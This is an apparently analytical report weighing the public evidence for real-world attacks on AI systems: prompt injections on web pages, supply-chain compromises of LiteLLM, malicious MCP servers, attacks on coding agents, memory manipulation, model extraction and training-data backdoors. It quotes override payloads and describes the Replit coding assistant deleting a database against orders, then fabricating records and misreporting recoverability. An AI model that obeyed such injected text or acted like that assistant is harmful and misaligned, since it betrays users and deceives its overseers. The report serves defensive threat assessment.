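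The reviewers accepted 5,408 of the 12,075 without checking them because the text was in an HTTP header, a short technical message that a web server sends ahead of the page. That seems reasonable, since tutorials are unlikely to appear in headers.

The results work out at about 11 hosts and 8 pages with injections per million, so an agent that opened archived pages at random would find one about every 124,000 pages. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common on some kinds of site, including job listings and shops.

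Page counts and host counts can differ greatly. One template, which asks the AI to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Site owners had put about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl on their own sites, while less than 2% came from comments or forum posts. The page count therefore depends heavily on how many pages a few owners have.

Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, and found injections on another 1,757 hosts, about six times as many as in Common Crawl. Because the team retrieved only matches, these cases can't show how common injections are, but they do show how much a web archive can miss. Of the 2,042 hosts found in total, 1,018 had injections that used the same template, so one person or one piece of software may be responsible for about half of the cases.

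### What the injections ask for

The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections from the three sources by apparent purpose. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply |
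| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Promote someone or something | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions or other secrets |

Fewer than one in 1,000 tried to steal data. Another 157, which the table lists under disruption, contained commands such as "delete a database". Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who tells visiting AI systems to produce random numbers may only want to keep them away.

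To test whether such instructions work, the team picked 100 differently worded injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the code behind the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
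| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The 8% in the email assistant's evidence record is the rate for small models that read plain text. The closed commercial models followed the hidden instructions in only 5 of their 800 trials. Models that read plain text probably do worst because converting a page to text removes the code that shows a sentence was invisible to human readers.

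The low rates for HTML and full server responses are partly misleading, because those versions were often too long for the model to process and the resulting errors don't show resistance to the attack. The snapshots make a fairer comparison, since they kept the page's structure and caused few errors. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

These rates apply to crude instructions and a simple task. The models had no tools, so an injection succeeded if the model did something like answer in German. The trials can't show whether an agent would have sent anyone a file. If any of the 100 injections were in headers, the plain-text version would also have left them out, so the rate for instructions that reached a model would be higher than 3.9%.

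### Google's scan

Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2–3 billion pages. A program looked for common phrases, Google's Gemini model classified each match by intent, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions from site owners about how an AI should treat their pages. Some owners wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary. One tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data, but the example Google gave appears to be a site owner's experiment. Other injections told the AI to delete all files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google saw no large-scale use of the data-stealing methods that researchers had published.

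Google also found that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The editions also vary in size, so a larger edition could account for part of the increase unless Google corrected for that.

Both studies found that most injections on the web are crude and that few try to steal anything. However, they used the same archive and similar search phrases, so they would have missed many of the same attacks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had used different sources.

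### Payloads from security companies

Security companies tend to publish individual payloads and say little about how common they are. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One gives an AI agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls it a weaponised payload but doesn't name anyone who lost money to it or the other nine.

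Several of the ten look more like jokes or puzzles. One includes a demand for an API key but also an instruction not to "spit out the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is the secret that contestants have to find. Another is a request for a poem about corn, and a third is a request to repeat the word "cows". A fourth is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise.

The corn payload also includes a claim that the copyright owner forbids the AI from answering questions about the page. Sewani classes this as a denial-of-service attack, whereas Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted it as data protection. Sewani suggests that similar wording on different sites is a sign of organised tools, but it could equally mean that people copy a well-known phrase. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their cases, but they saw no proof of coordination.

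Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has better evidence of criminal intent. The security company found a site with instructions for a fake software library. The site contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. A GitHub account connected to the site had ten repositories that linked to similar sites. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so those payments don't show that any agent bought the licence.

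Zscaler then built its own agent with a way to pay and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them. Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact", although the test ran in a closed environment with no real money. In the terms used here, the site is a malicious payload in the field and the four payments are a laboratory demonstration.

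Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. One page contained 24 attempts. Unit 42 writes that people are actively weaponising prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in use. It rates severity by what the attacker wants, because defenders can rarely tell which payloads work. A command to delete a database therefore rates as "critical" even if no AI has ever run it.

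Google and Forcepoint published their reports in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* correctly noted that neither had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but other articles made stronger claims. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were hijacking companies' AI agents and gave Google as its source. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, cited both reports for a similar claim. Forcepoint itself later used stronger language than in its report, calling Sewani's ten payloads "working attacks" on another page.

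| Source | Claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Attackers are experimenting | Payloads on archived pages |
| Zscaler | "Real-world impact" | Two live campaigns, and tests in a closed environment |
| Forcepoint | "Working attacks" | Ten payloads on live sites, with no known victim |
| AI News | Pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" | Google's scan |
| Freestone | Attackers are hitting AI systems in use | Google's and Forcepoint's reports |

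Forcepoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against these attacks. Google sells both AI assistants and security services, so it has reasons to reassure customers and to worry them. These interests are more likely to affect which payloads a company shows and what it calls them than to lead it to fake them, and Sewani and Zscaler list the web addresses so that others can check. A team reading such a report should look for a victim, a log or a sum of money. If it finds only a payload, it should enter at most "yes" under "Attempted?" and leave "Succeeded?" as unknown.

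### What a web scan can't cover

Web scans don't cover email, the only route by which a stranger can reach the email assistant. They also leave out shared documents, calendars and other private data. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, treats such data as a route into Google's office software and warns that an attack may not need any input from the user. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it has little from Facebook, LinkedIn or X. Google said it would study social media separately.

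An attacker can also avoid a scan deliberately, by having a website send hidden instructions to a particular AI agent and an innocent page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. The rival firm that wants one contract would have even less reason to put its instructions on a public page, and would send them by email instead.

A search for fixed phrases finds only familiar wording, mostly in English. It misses instructions inside images and polite requests that don't mention ignoring anything. Some attackers already work to avoid detection. The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found had invisible characters between letters, Cyrillic letters in place of identical-looking Latin ones, and code that assembled the instruction only after the page had loaded.

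Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the pages and found that about two-thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. That share may overstate how long injections usually last, because a monthly archive is much more likely to catch text that stays up for a year than text that stays up for a weekend. A fake shop that a criminal takes down after a few days may never appear in it.

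For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. That is true of the number of injections, but the malicious share could be too high or too low. Thieves have more reason to hide from a crawler than pranksters or annoyed site owners do, so the true share of thefts is probably higher than 13 in 15,387.

### Incident databases

A web scan counts payloads, while incident databases such as the AI Incident Database are meant to record events, including attacks unrelated to the web. But these databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported.

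The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects events from news articles. Software labels each event an *incident* if harm occurred, or a *hazard* if harm could plausibly follow, and AI writes the summaries.

Entries in the OECD's monitor cover very different numbers of events. *JADEPUFFER* (2026) covers one campaign, in which ransomware run by a language model reportedly attacked company databases. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 reports, all from one month, of AI systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control. *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) covers a year of cyberattacks worldwide. Its summary gives a figure of 1,968 attacks a week for organisations worldwide, which is far too low for a world total and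 is presumably an average per organisation.

Each of these adds one entry to the monitor. Pustozerova and colleagues use the monitor's total in a chart of AI incidents over time. A rising line is good evidence that newspapers are writing more about AI harms. It's much weaker evidence about the number of attacks, because ten newspapers might cover one strange event while nobody covers a hundred ordinary ones.

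MITRE also runs a scheme for organisations to share reports of AI incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it was designed for AI systems in general and doesn't cover features specific to agents.

### What the law requires companies to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

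The reporting duty in Article 73 won't produce a full count of attacks. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, only harm triggers it. If an attacker takes control of an agent but causes none of the harms listed in the Act, the provider doesn't have to report it. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would fall outside the rule for that reason. The duty also applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The company's email assistant probably isn't high-risk, and the company uses the system rather than providing it.

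Companies may also avoid reporting because they fear exposing trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest aviation as a model, where EU rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and protect people who file reports from punishment. A similar system for AI could collect reports of the near misses that Article 73 leaves out.

### What reports about agents lack

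Better reporting rules would help only if companies recorded the right facts. Pustozerova and colleagues collected the views of 23 experts in September 2026 and found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. A report about a spam filter may need little more than the message and how the filter classified it, but an agent can take dozens of steps between reading the attacker's text and causing damage, and its memory may have changed along the way.

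Suppose a customer complains that the email assistant sent a contract to a stranger. The report would need to answer questions like these:

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which text did the model have in front of it? | The instruction may have been there only for a moment. |
| What had the assistant saved in its notes, and when? | The attacker's email may have arrived three weeks earlier. |
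| Which tools did the assistant actually use? | A list of permitted tools shows only what it could have used. |
| Whose login did it use for each action? | The fault may lie in the permissions. |
| Did a person approve the message? | An assistant that normally needs approval may have acted alone this time. |

Without the answer about saved notes, an investigator might decide that the model had made a mistake and record the attack as an accident, or not record it at all. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't explicitly require the logs to include tool calls or changes to memory. Six months may also be too short if someone plants false information gradually.

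Detailed logs can contain private emails and business secrets, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody might attack a system just to force its owner to disclose them in a report. They distinguish what a company should keep from what it should publish, and suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of a written account. Broad categories protect the victim but make it harder for other companies to judge whether the same attack could work against them.

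### PromptLock

Records can also include attacks that never took place. On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first ransomware to use AI, and named it PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used one of OpenAI's freely available models to write small programs that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them.

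ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. The company called it a proof of concept in its press release and said in its blog post that nobody had seen it in actual attacks. On the same day, however, Witts (2025) wrote in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* that ESET had discovered it "in the wild".

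The files came from New York University. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the confusion began when the university's researchers uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal without marking it as academic work. ESET added a note to its blog post on 3 September, after the researchers contacted it. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, confirms the prototype's origin. It says ESET learned of this two days after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the date of ESET's note. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

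ESET stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The claim is fair if "case" means a piece of software, but many readers probably took it to mean a crime.

The mistake remained in parts of the record after the correction. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly labels the event a hazard. But the monitor also labels each news article separately, and it marked two of the five articles under this entry, both published after ESET had added its note, as incidents in which harm had occurred. A count of articles instead of events would therefore have included two attacks that never happened.

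PromptLock was a laboratory demonstration, but that doesn't mean the danger of AI ransomware was imaginary. One of the NYU researchers warned that criminals were probably working on something similar, and the OECD's entry for JADEPUFFER followed ten months later. A team that classified PromptLock as a laboratory demonstration in 2025 would have been right at the time, but would also have had good reason to check that classification again later.

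### What an empty record shows

Sometimes a team searches all these sources and finds no case of the attack it is worried about. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely an attack would have been to leave a public trace.

Suppose, using invented figures, that victims notice 10% of the thefts carried out through email assistants, that they trace half of those to the assistant, and that one in five of the traced cases becomes public. Only 1% of thefts would then be recorded. If 20 thefts had taken place, the chance that none were recorded would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because the attacker demands payment. If one in five ransomware attacks became public, the chance that none of 20 were recorded would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

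A lack of recorded attacks is good evidence that there has been no wave of ransomware, but it does little to rule out a small number of quiet thefts, because victims can miss break-ins. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not notice the intrusion.

A lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence if there were few targets. If no attacks were reported in years when hardly any company let an AI send email, that doesn't show what will happen once thousands do. The sources also overlap. Databases draw on news stories that may all repeat one security company's blog post, so five sources that mention no victim may reflect a single investigation that found none.

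The company with the email assistant can improve on the public record by searching its own mail, which no web scan covers. It could look for the usual injection phrases and for hidden text, such as white letters on a white background. At 500 emails a day, it would have 100,000 to search after 200 days. If it finds no injections, it can be about 95% confident that they make up no more than 3 in 100,000 of its emails, or roughly one every two months. That limit applies only to injections the search would recognise, and only while the same kinds of people email the company.

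## What has been seen in the field, by type of attack

In the best-documented attacks on AI deployments in 2026, thieves stole access keys and used them to put malicious code into software that AI developers install. These attacks didn't involve fooling a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported in the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of leading models and were relying on long-established supply-chain methods. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in reporting no breakthrough, but several cases support its finding about supply-chain methods.

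### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Developers download it about 23 million times a week, according to the security company Socket. A computer that runs LiteLLM often holds keys to paid AI services and cloud accounts, so it is a valuable target for attackers.

The first attack began with a different product. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM used it in its automated security checks. The attack reached LiteLLM in four steps:

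1. In late February a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw sent Trivy's developers a proposed change to their code. An automated process ran the new code with access to the project's secrets, and the code stole an access token, as Sharma (2026) describes in *hackerbot-claw*.
2. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).
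3. On 19 March an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It stole secrets while the normal scan also ran, so users saw the results they expected.
4. On 24 March somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives Trivy as the probable way in.

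The malicious versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM warned that some victims might not have installed its software themselves, because other packages, such as agent frameworks, can install it automatically.

In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A second company, CloudSEK, estimated that the theft had exposed close to 2,500 organisations. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary, raises this to "over 2,500". All three figures measure exposure; a company's domain can appear in the archive even if nobody used the stolen data to break in.

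Google has better evidence of harm from the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and other projects. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for them and made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, worked on many cases linked to the campaign. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to the group.

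Some press reports confuse these events. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* says that the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for three hours and that anyone who updated also installed "an autonomous attack bot named hackerbot-claw". According to LiteLLM, the packages were live for about 40 minutes and contained a credential stealer.

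The evidence for who did it also points to TeamPCP. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a repository description contained the message "teampcp owns BerriAI" (BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM), and Aqua found the group's name inside the Trivy malware. Aqua warns that the name could be a false flag, although the malware also resembles the group's earlier tools. hackerbot-claw's theft in February may have made the later attacks possible, but that doesn't show that a bot carried them all out.

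A team that believed the press version might look for defences against autonomous AI attackers. The maintainers' accounts suggest the more routine work of cancelling every credential after a break-in and checking that none still works.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

On 21 October, an attacker published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time through the project's own release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May.

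On 27 May somebody at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but it never cancelled the master key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform.

The platform's agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They needed only a GitHub token with permission to propose changes, but the one they had came from the organisation owner's account and gave full control of every repository. The attacker copied that token and used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

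A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

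This was a case of excessive agency in which nobody tricked an agent. A threat model that recorded the worst action each credential allows would have listed "replace the software that all our customers install" next to the agents' GitHub token.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 104 minutes. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This figure overstates the number of victims, because automated systems can download the same package many times. Developers normally download LiteLLM about 237,000 times in 104 minutes, so most systems probably stayed on an older version.

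The code ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if the program had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Besides cloud logins, it searched for the files that AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex use to log in. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins gave access to. Criminals use such logins to run AI services at the account owner's expense. There is good evidence that the attacker used stolen logins, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, so there is no public figure for the losses.

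The first explanation was wrong here too. On 22 October Help Net Security quoted LiteLLM's suspicion that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. Jensen and Wang corrected this the next day. The real problem was a key that somebody forgot to cancel, so a team that filled in its evidence record on the first day would have wrongly recorded a need for faster patching.

The March attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software), because the image specified exact versions of the packages it needed. But in October the attacker replaced the public Docker images as well.

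### Malicious add-ons

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that connects an AI agent to an outside tool or service. The first malicious one that researchers found in the field was postmark-mcp, which let agents send email. Its publisher released 15 clean versions, then added one line of code that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address.

This case resembles the email assistant more closely than LiteLLM does. The agent would have behaved normally, no email would have contained hidden instructions, and a test at installation would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came with a later update.

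Attacks through OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, followed a similar course. Researchers had shown what a poisoned skill could do, and in early 2026 Google saw people distributing malicious packages disguised as skills, with hidden routines for running commands on the user's computer. OpenClaw's registry now scans every skill automatically and can block it or attach a warning. Google also worries about legitimate skills that handle passwords insecurely, since a thief can collect those passwords by other means.

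Attacks can affect AI products without targeting them specifically. In May 2026, one campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the official package for using the models of Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack explains that its users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads the package.

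Supply-chain compromise has the strongest field record of any attack discussed here, and there are still new victims. The laboratory version, in which a backdoor hidden in a ready-made model survives further training, is a more unusual way to reach the same customers than the attacks seen in the field.

### Exposed and unpatched AI services

Attackers have also broken into AI software through ordinary programming errors, such as the Langflow flaw in CISA's catalogue. Many more flaws become public without a known attack. LiteLLM disclosed at least six in its gateway during 2026. Three required the attacker to have a valid key already, and two affected only systems with particular settings. The sixth was in the code that checks keys, and a researcher reported it through the company's bug bounty programme.

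Accidents were more frequent than successful attacks. LiteLLM's index of incident reports describes at least 11 problems in 2026 that came from its own bugs or changes, compared with two malicious releases. In July, a faulty update stopped a cost-saving feature from working properly, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled until the company fixed it six days later. In another case, a safety check could write customers' API keys into logs that other staff could read and a thief might later find.

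These numbers come from one unusually open company, and two malicious releases can do far more damage than 11 bugs. Still, they are a good reason for a team that lists only attackers as threats to add bugs to the list.

### Prompt injection against coding agents

hackerbot-claw provides a rare comparison between prompt injection and older methods, because the same attacker tried both in the same week. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. A person may have been directing it. Between 21 February and 2 March it attacked at least seven software projects. Sharma, whose company StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, examined the logs. Six of the attacks went as follows.

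| Target | Where the attacker put the commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software | A script that checks contributions | The script ran and sent out a token with write access |
| Akri, an open-source project | A script that updates version numbers | The script ran |
| A Microsoft project | The name of a branch, a separate line of changes | The command apparently ran, judging by a long delay |
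| A Datadog project | The names of files | The command apparently ran, again judging by a delay |
| Trivy | A step that sets up the software | The attacker stole a token and took over the repository |
| ambient-code | A file of instructions for Claude Code | Claude refused |

The project targeted in the ambient-code attack used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker took a file that Claude Code reads as trusted guidance and replaced its contents with instructions to edit a page, save the edit and post a comment approving the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the trick and warned the project's developers. The attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary review rules, and Claude refused those too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

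The attack would probably have failed even if Claude had obeyed. The project had given the reviewer only four commands, for reading and commenting, so it might have posted the false approval but could not have edited or saved anything. However, the project had carelessly let any GitHub user start a review and given the process permission to change the code.

The one attack in the table that depended on persuading a language model failed, while the five that depended on ordinary programming mistakes apparently succeeded. Two attempts against one model are too few to show that coding agents are safe, especially since a well-trained automated attacker usually beat Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tests run without safeguards. But an attacker who has a choice will often find ordinary programming mistakes easier to exploit.

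In a case that came out of the Trivy break-in, somebody published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. SecurityWeek reports that they contained a long prompt in ordinary language. The prompt was meant for AI agents already installed on developers' computers. According to Robert, the prompt in one version instructed the agent to write its findings in a report and upload them to a repository with a particular name in the developer's own GitHub account. The extension was available for about 34 hours, and no public repository with that name exists.

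The missing repository is reassuring, but it could have been private or deleted by its owner. The case also falls between two types of attack, because the attacker had already put malicious software on the computer and wanted to use the victim's AI agent to search that computer. A company could block prompt injection in every email and web page and still be exposed to this attack.

### Prompt injection against assistants and browsers

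For office assistants and browsers, much of the evidence consists of flaws that researchers reported and payloads with no known victim. EchoLeak is the best-known flaw. Pustozerova and colleagues list three more, in Microsoft's Copilot products and GitHub Copilot, that have CVE numbers (public identifiers for software flaws). A CVE number confirms that a product had a weakness but doesn't show that anybody stole data through it.

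The payloads on public websites show that people are attempting these attacks. The clearest criminal example is the fake software library that Zscaler reported, though it too has no confirmed victim.

Indirect prompt injection should rank higher in a threat model than its record of harm alone would justify, because attempts against working systems are confirmed, an attempt costs almost nothing, and a victim may not notice. However, there is much less public evidence of harm from it than from stolen credentials, so a company that has dealt with neither problem should probably start with its credentials.

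### How OWASP's evidence changed in a year

The record has grown quickly. The 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* mainly listed plausible threats. Version 2.01, published in June 2026, attaches numbered vulnerabilities, suppliers' warnings or reports of breaches to nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's summary.

The three kinds of evidence are not equally strong. A numbered vulnerability often means that a researcher found a fault and reported it. One example in OWASP's report is Cursor, a coding tool that can run commands on an approved list without asking the user. An attacker could alter the tool's environment so that an approved command did something harmful. The fault is well worth fixing, but only a breach report would show that it had harmed anyone.

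The number of security warnings per project is also hard to interpret. OWASP's contributors counted 57 for n8n, which automates office tasks, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. A high count could mean that a product is badly made, or that many researchers examine it and its maker publishes what they find. An obscure product may have no warnings because no researchers have examined it.

Help Net Security's headline attributes most security failures of agents in production to prompt injection, but the supporting evidence is a count of risk categories, not incidents. OWASP connects prompt injection with six of its ten categories of risk for agents. That could be true even if nine out of ten break-ins fell into a category unrelated to prompt injection. The LiteLLM compromise that opens the same article didn't need prompt injection.

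OWASP also includes a failure with no attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a working database after its user told it to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered. OWASP's contributors argue that safety and security teams should work together on such systems, because the permissions that allowed this accident would also have helped an attacker.

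### Manipulated memory and recommendations

HiddenLayer's OpenClaw demonstration showed that instructions planted once can stay in an agent's later prompts. The best field evidence for this kind of manipulation comes from advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft described websites with buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies over 60 days.

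Ordinary businesses were behind these prompts, and the potential victims were their own visitors. A visitor who clicked to save reading time might get slanted advice about software or health weeks later and have no reason to connect it to that click. The delay also makes the harm hard to measure. Counting prompts shows that companies tried to influence assistants, but not how often the advice changed or whether anyone lost money by following it.

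A few years ago, there was less evidence of attempts to manipulate recommendations. Raff and colleagues noted that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, documented no practical attacks in the field. Businesses have always wanted better recommendations, but influencing an assistant may now take only one sentence and a button.

MITRE's definition of a realised technique requires a "threat actor", and a marketing department doesn't fit that term well. A company that relies on an assistant to choose suppliers should still count the technique as realised, because the effect on its decisions would be the same.

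### Model extraction

Researchers have trained working copies of commercial models on the models' own answers, as in the translation-service case. Companies now do this on a much larger scale. In the February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy parts of its Gemini models. They used ordinary access to the models but violated the terms of service.

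One campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it write out its full reasoning, which it normally only summarizes for users. The aim was apparently to train another model to reason in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning. It doesn't say how useful the answers were to the people who collected them.

The same month, Anthropic described larger campaigns, accusing three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. A limit on each account would have done little, so the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. Both reports come from companies that were accusing competitors or customers, and outsiders can't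 check the logs.

The evidence is strong enough to call extraction a realised threat, but it doesn't affect most organisations. Google says that it doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't expose their data or interrupt the service. The company with the email assistant rents its model, so it has none of its own to copy. A firm that has spent heavily on building a model to analyse financial data and sells access to it should take the threat seriously.

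### Evasion of classifiers

Criminals have been getting past spam filters and malware detectors for decades, and they still mostly use simple tricks. Google describes two pieces of malware that contain large amounts of useless code. Attackers with suspected links to Russia used them against organisations in Ukraine. One checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In the other, comments in the code mark the parts that do nothing, which suggests that the attacker asked a language model for harmless-looking filler and didn't tidy up the result.

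The idea is the same as in the Cylance demonstration, but those researchers had studied how a particular product worked. The attackers Google describes seem to have added padding to their code without knowing whether it would work. Google infers the padding's purpose from the code itself and doesn't report which detectors it fooled.

Fraud against identity checks has the clearest record of financial loss, because of the Chinese tax case. The fraudsters in that case needed a convincing face and did not need to make changes too small for a person to see. The victims are usually government agencies, banks or the people whose identities the fraudsters used.

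Optimised attacks are common in the research literature, but there is much less evidence of them in the field. Pustozerova and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that attackers had not yet used attacks optimised against a target model on a large scale. This does not rule out a few skilled attackers who have gone undetected. Still, tests with cropped images, padded files and stolen photographs will be closer to what most organisations face than tests with calculated changes to individual pixels.

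### Training-data poisoning

Many early papers on poisoning assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that far less could be enough. They trained language models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by nonsense. About 250 such documents gave every model a backdoor that made it produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much data.

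If a developer trains a model on a billion web pages, an attacker who had to control 1% of them would need 10 million pages, which almost nobody could manage. Writing 250 pages would take a week or two, or an afternoon with a language model, although the attacker would still have to get the developer to collect them.

The result covers only a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense, which is a mild harm and easy to test for. A backdoor that makes a model leak data or write insecure code may be harder to plant. Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and developers train them further after the first stage, which might weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

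By comparison, few poisoning attacks have been recorded in the field. Raff and colleagues noted that a 2022 survey of such attacks identified no real-life examples. The best-known case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, dates from 2016 and was much simpler, because Tay learned directly from its conversations with Twitter users. Microsoft was the victim, and the damage was obvious within a day.

A hidden backdoor does nothing until somebody uses its trigger, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that no model contains one. A company that rents a model can't inspect the training data, but it can limit what the model is allowed to do, which helps whatever the cause of the bad behaviour. A company that trains a system on its customers' messages or ratings has more reason to worry, because Tay had the same weakness.

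### Membership inference and physical patches

Membership inference and physical patches are prominent in the research literature, but there is little record of criminals using them. None of the eight well-known cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed in 2023 involved membership inference, and the only one involving a patch was an academic demonstration with a patch on a hat. Eight cases can't prove that an attack never happens, but people had cited these cases as evidence of real danger.

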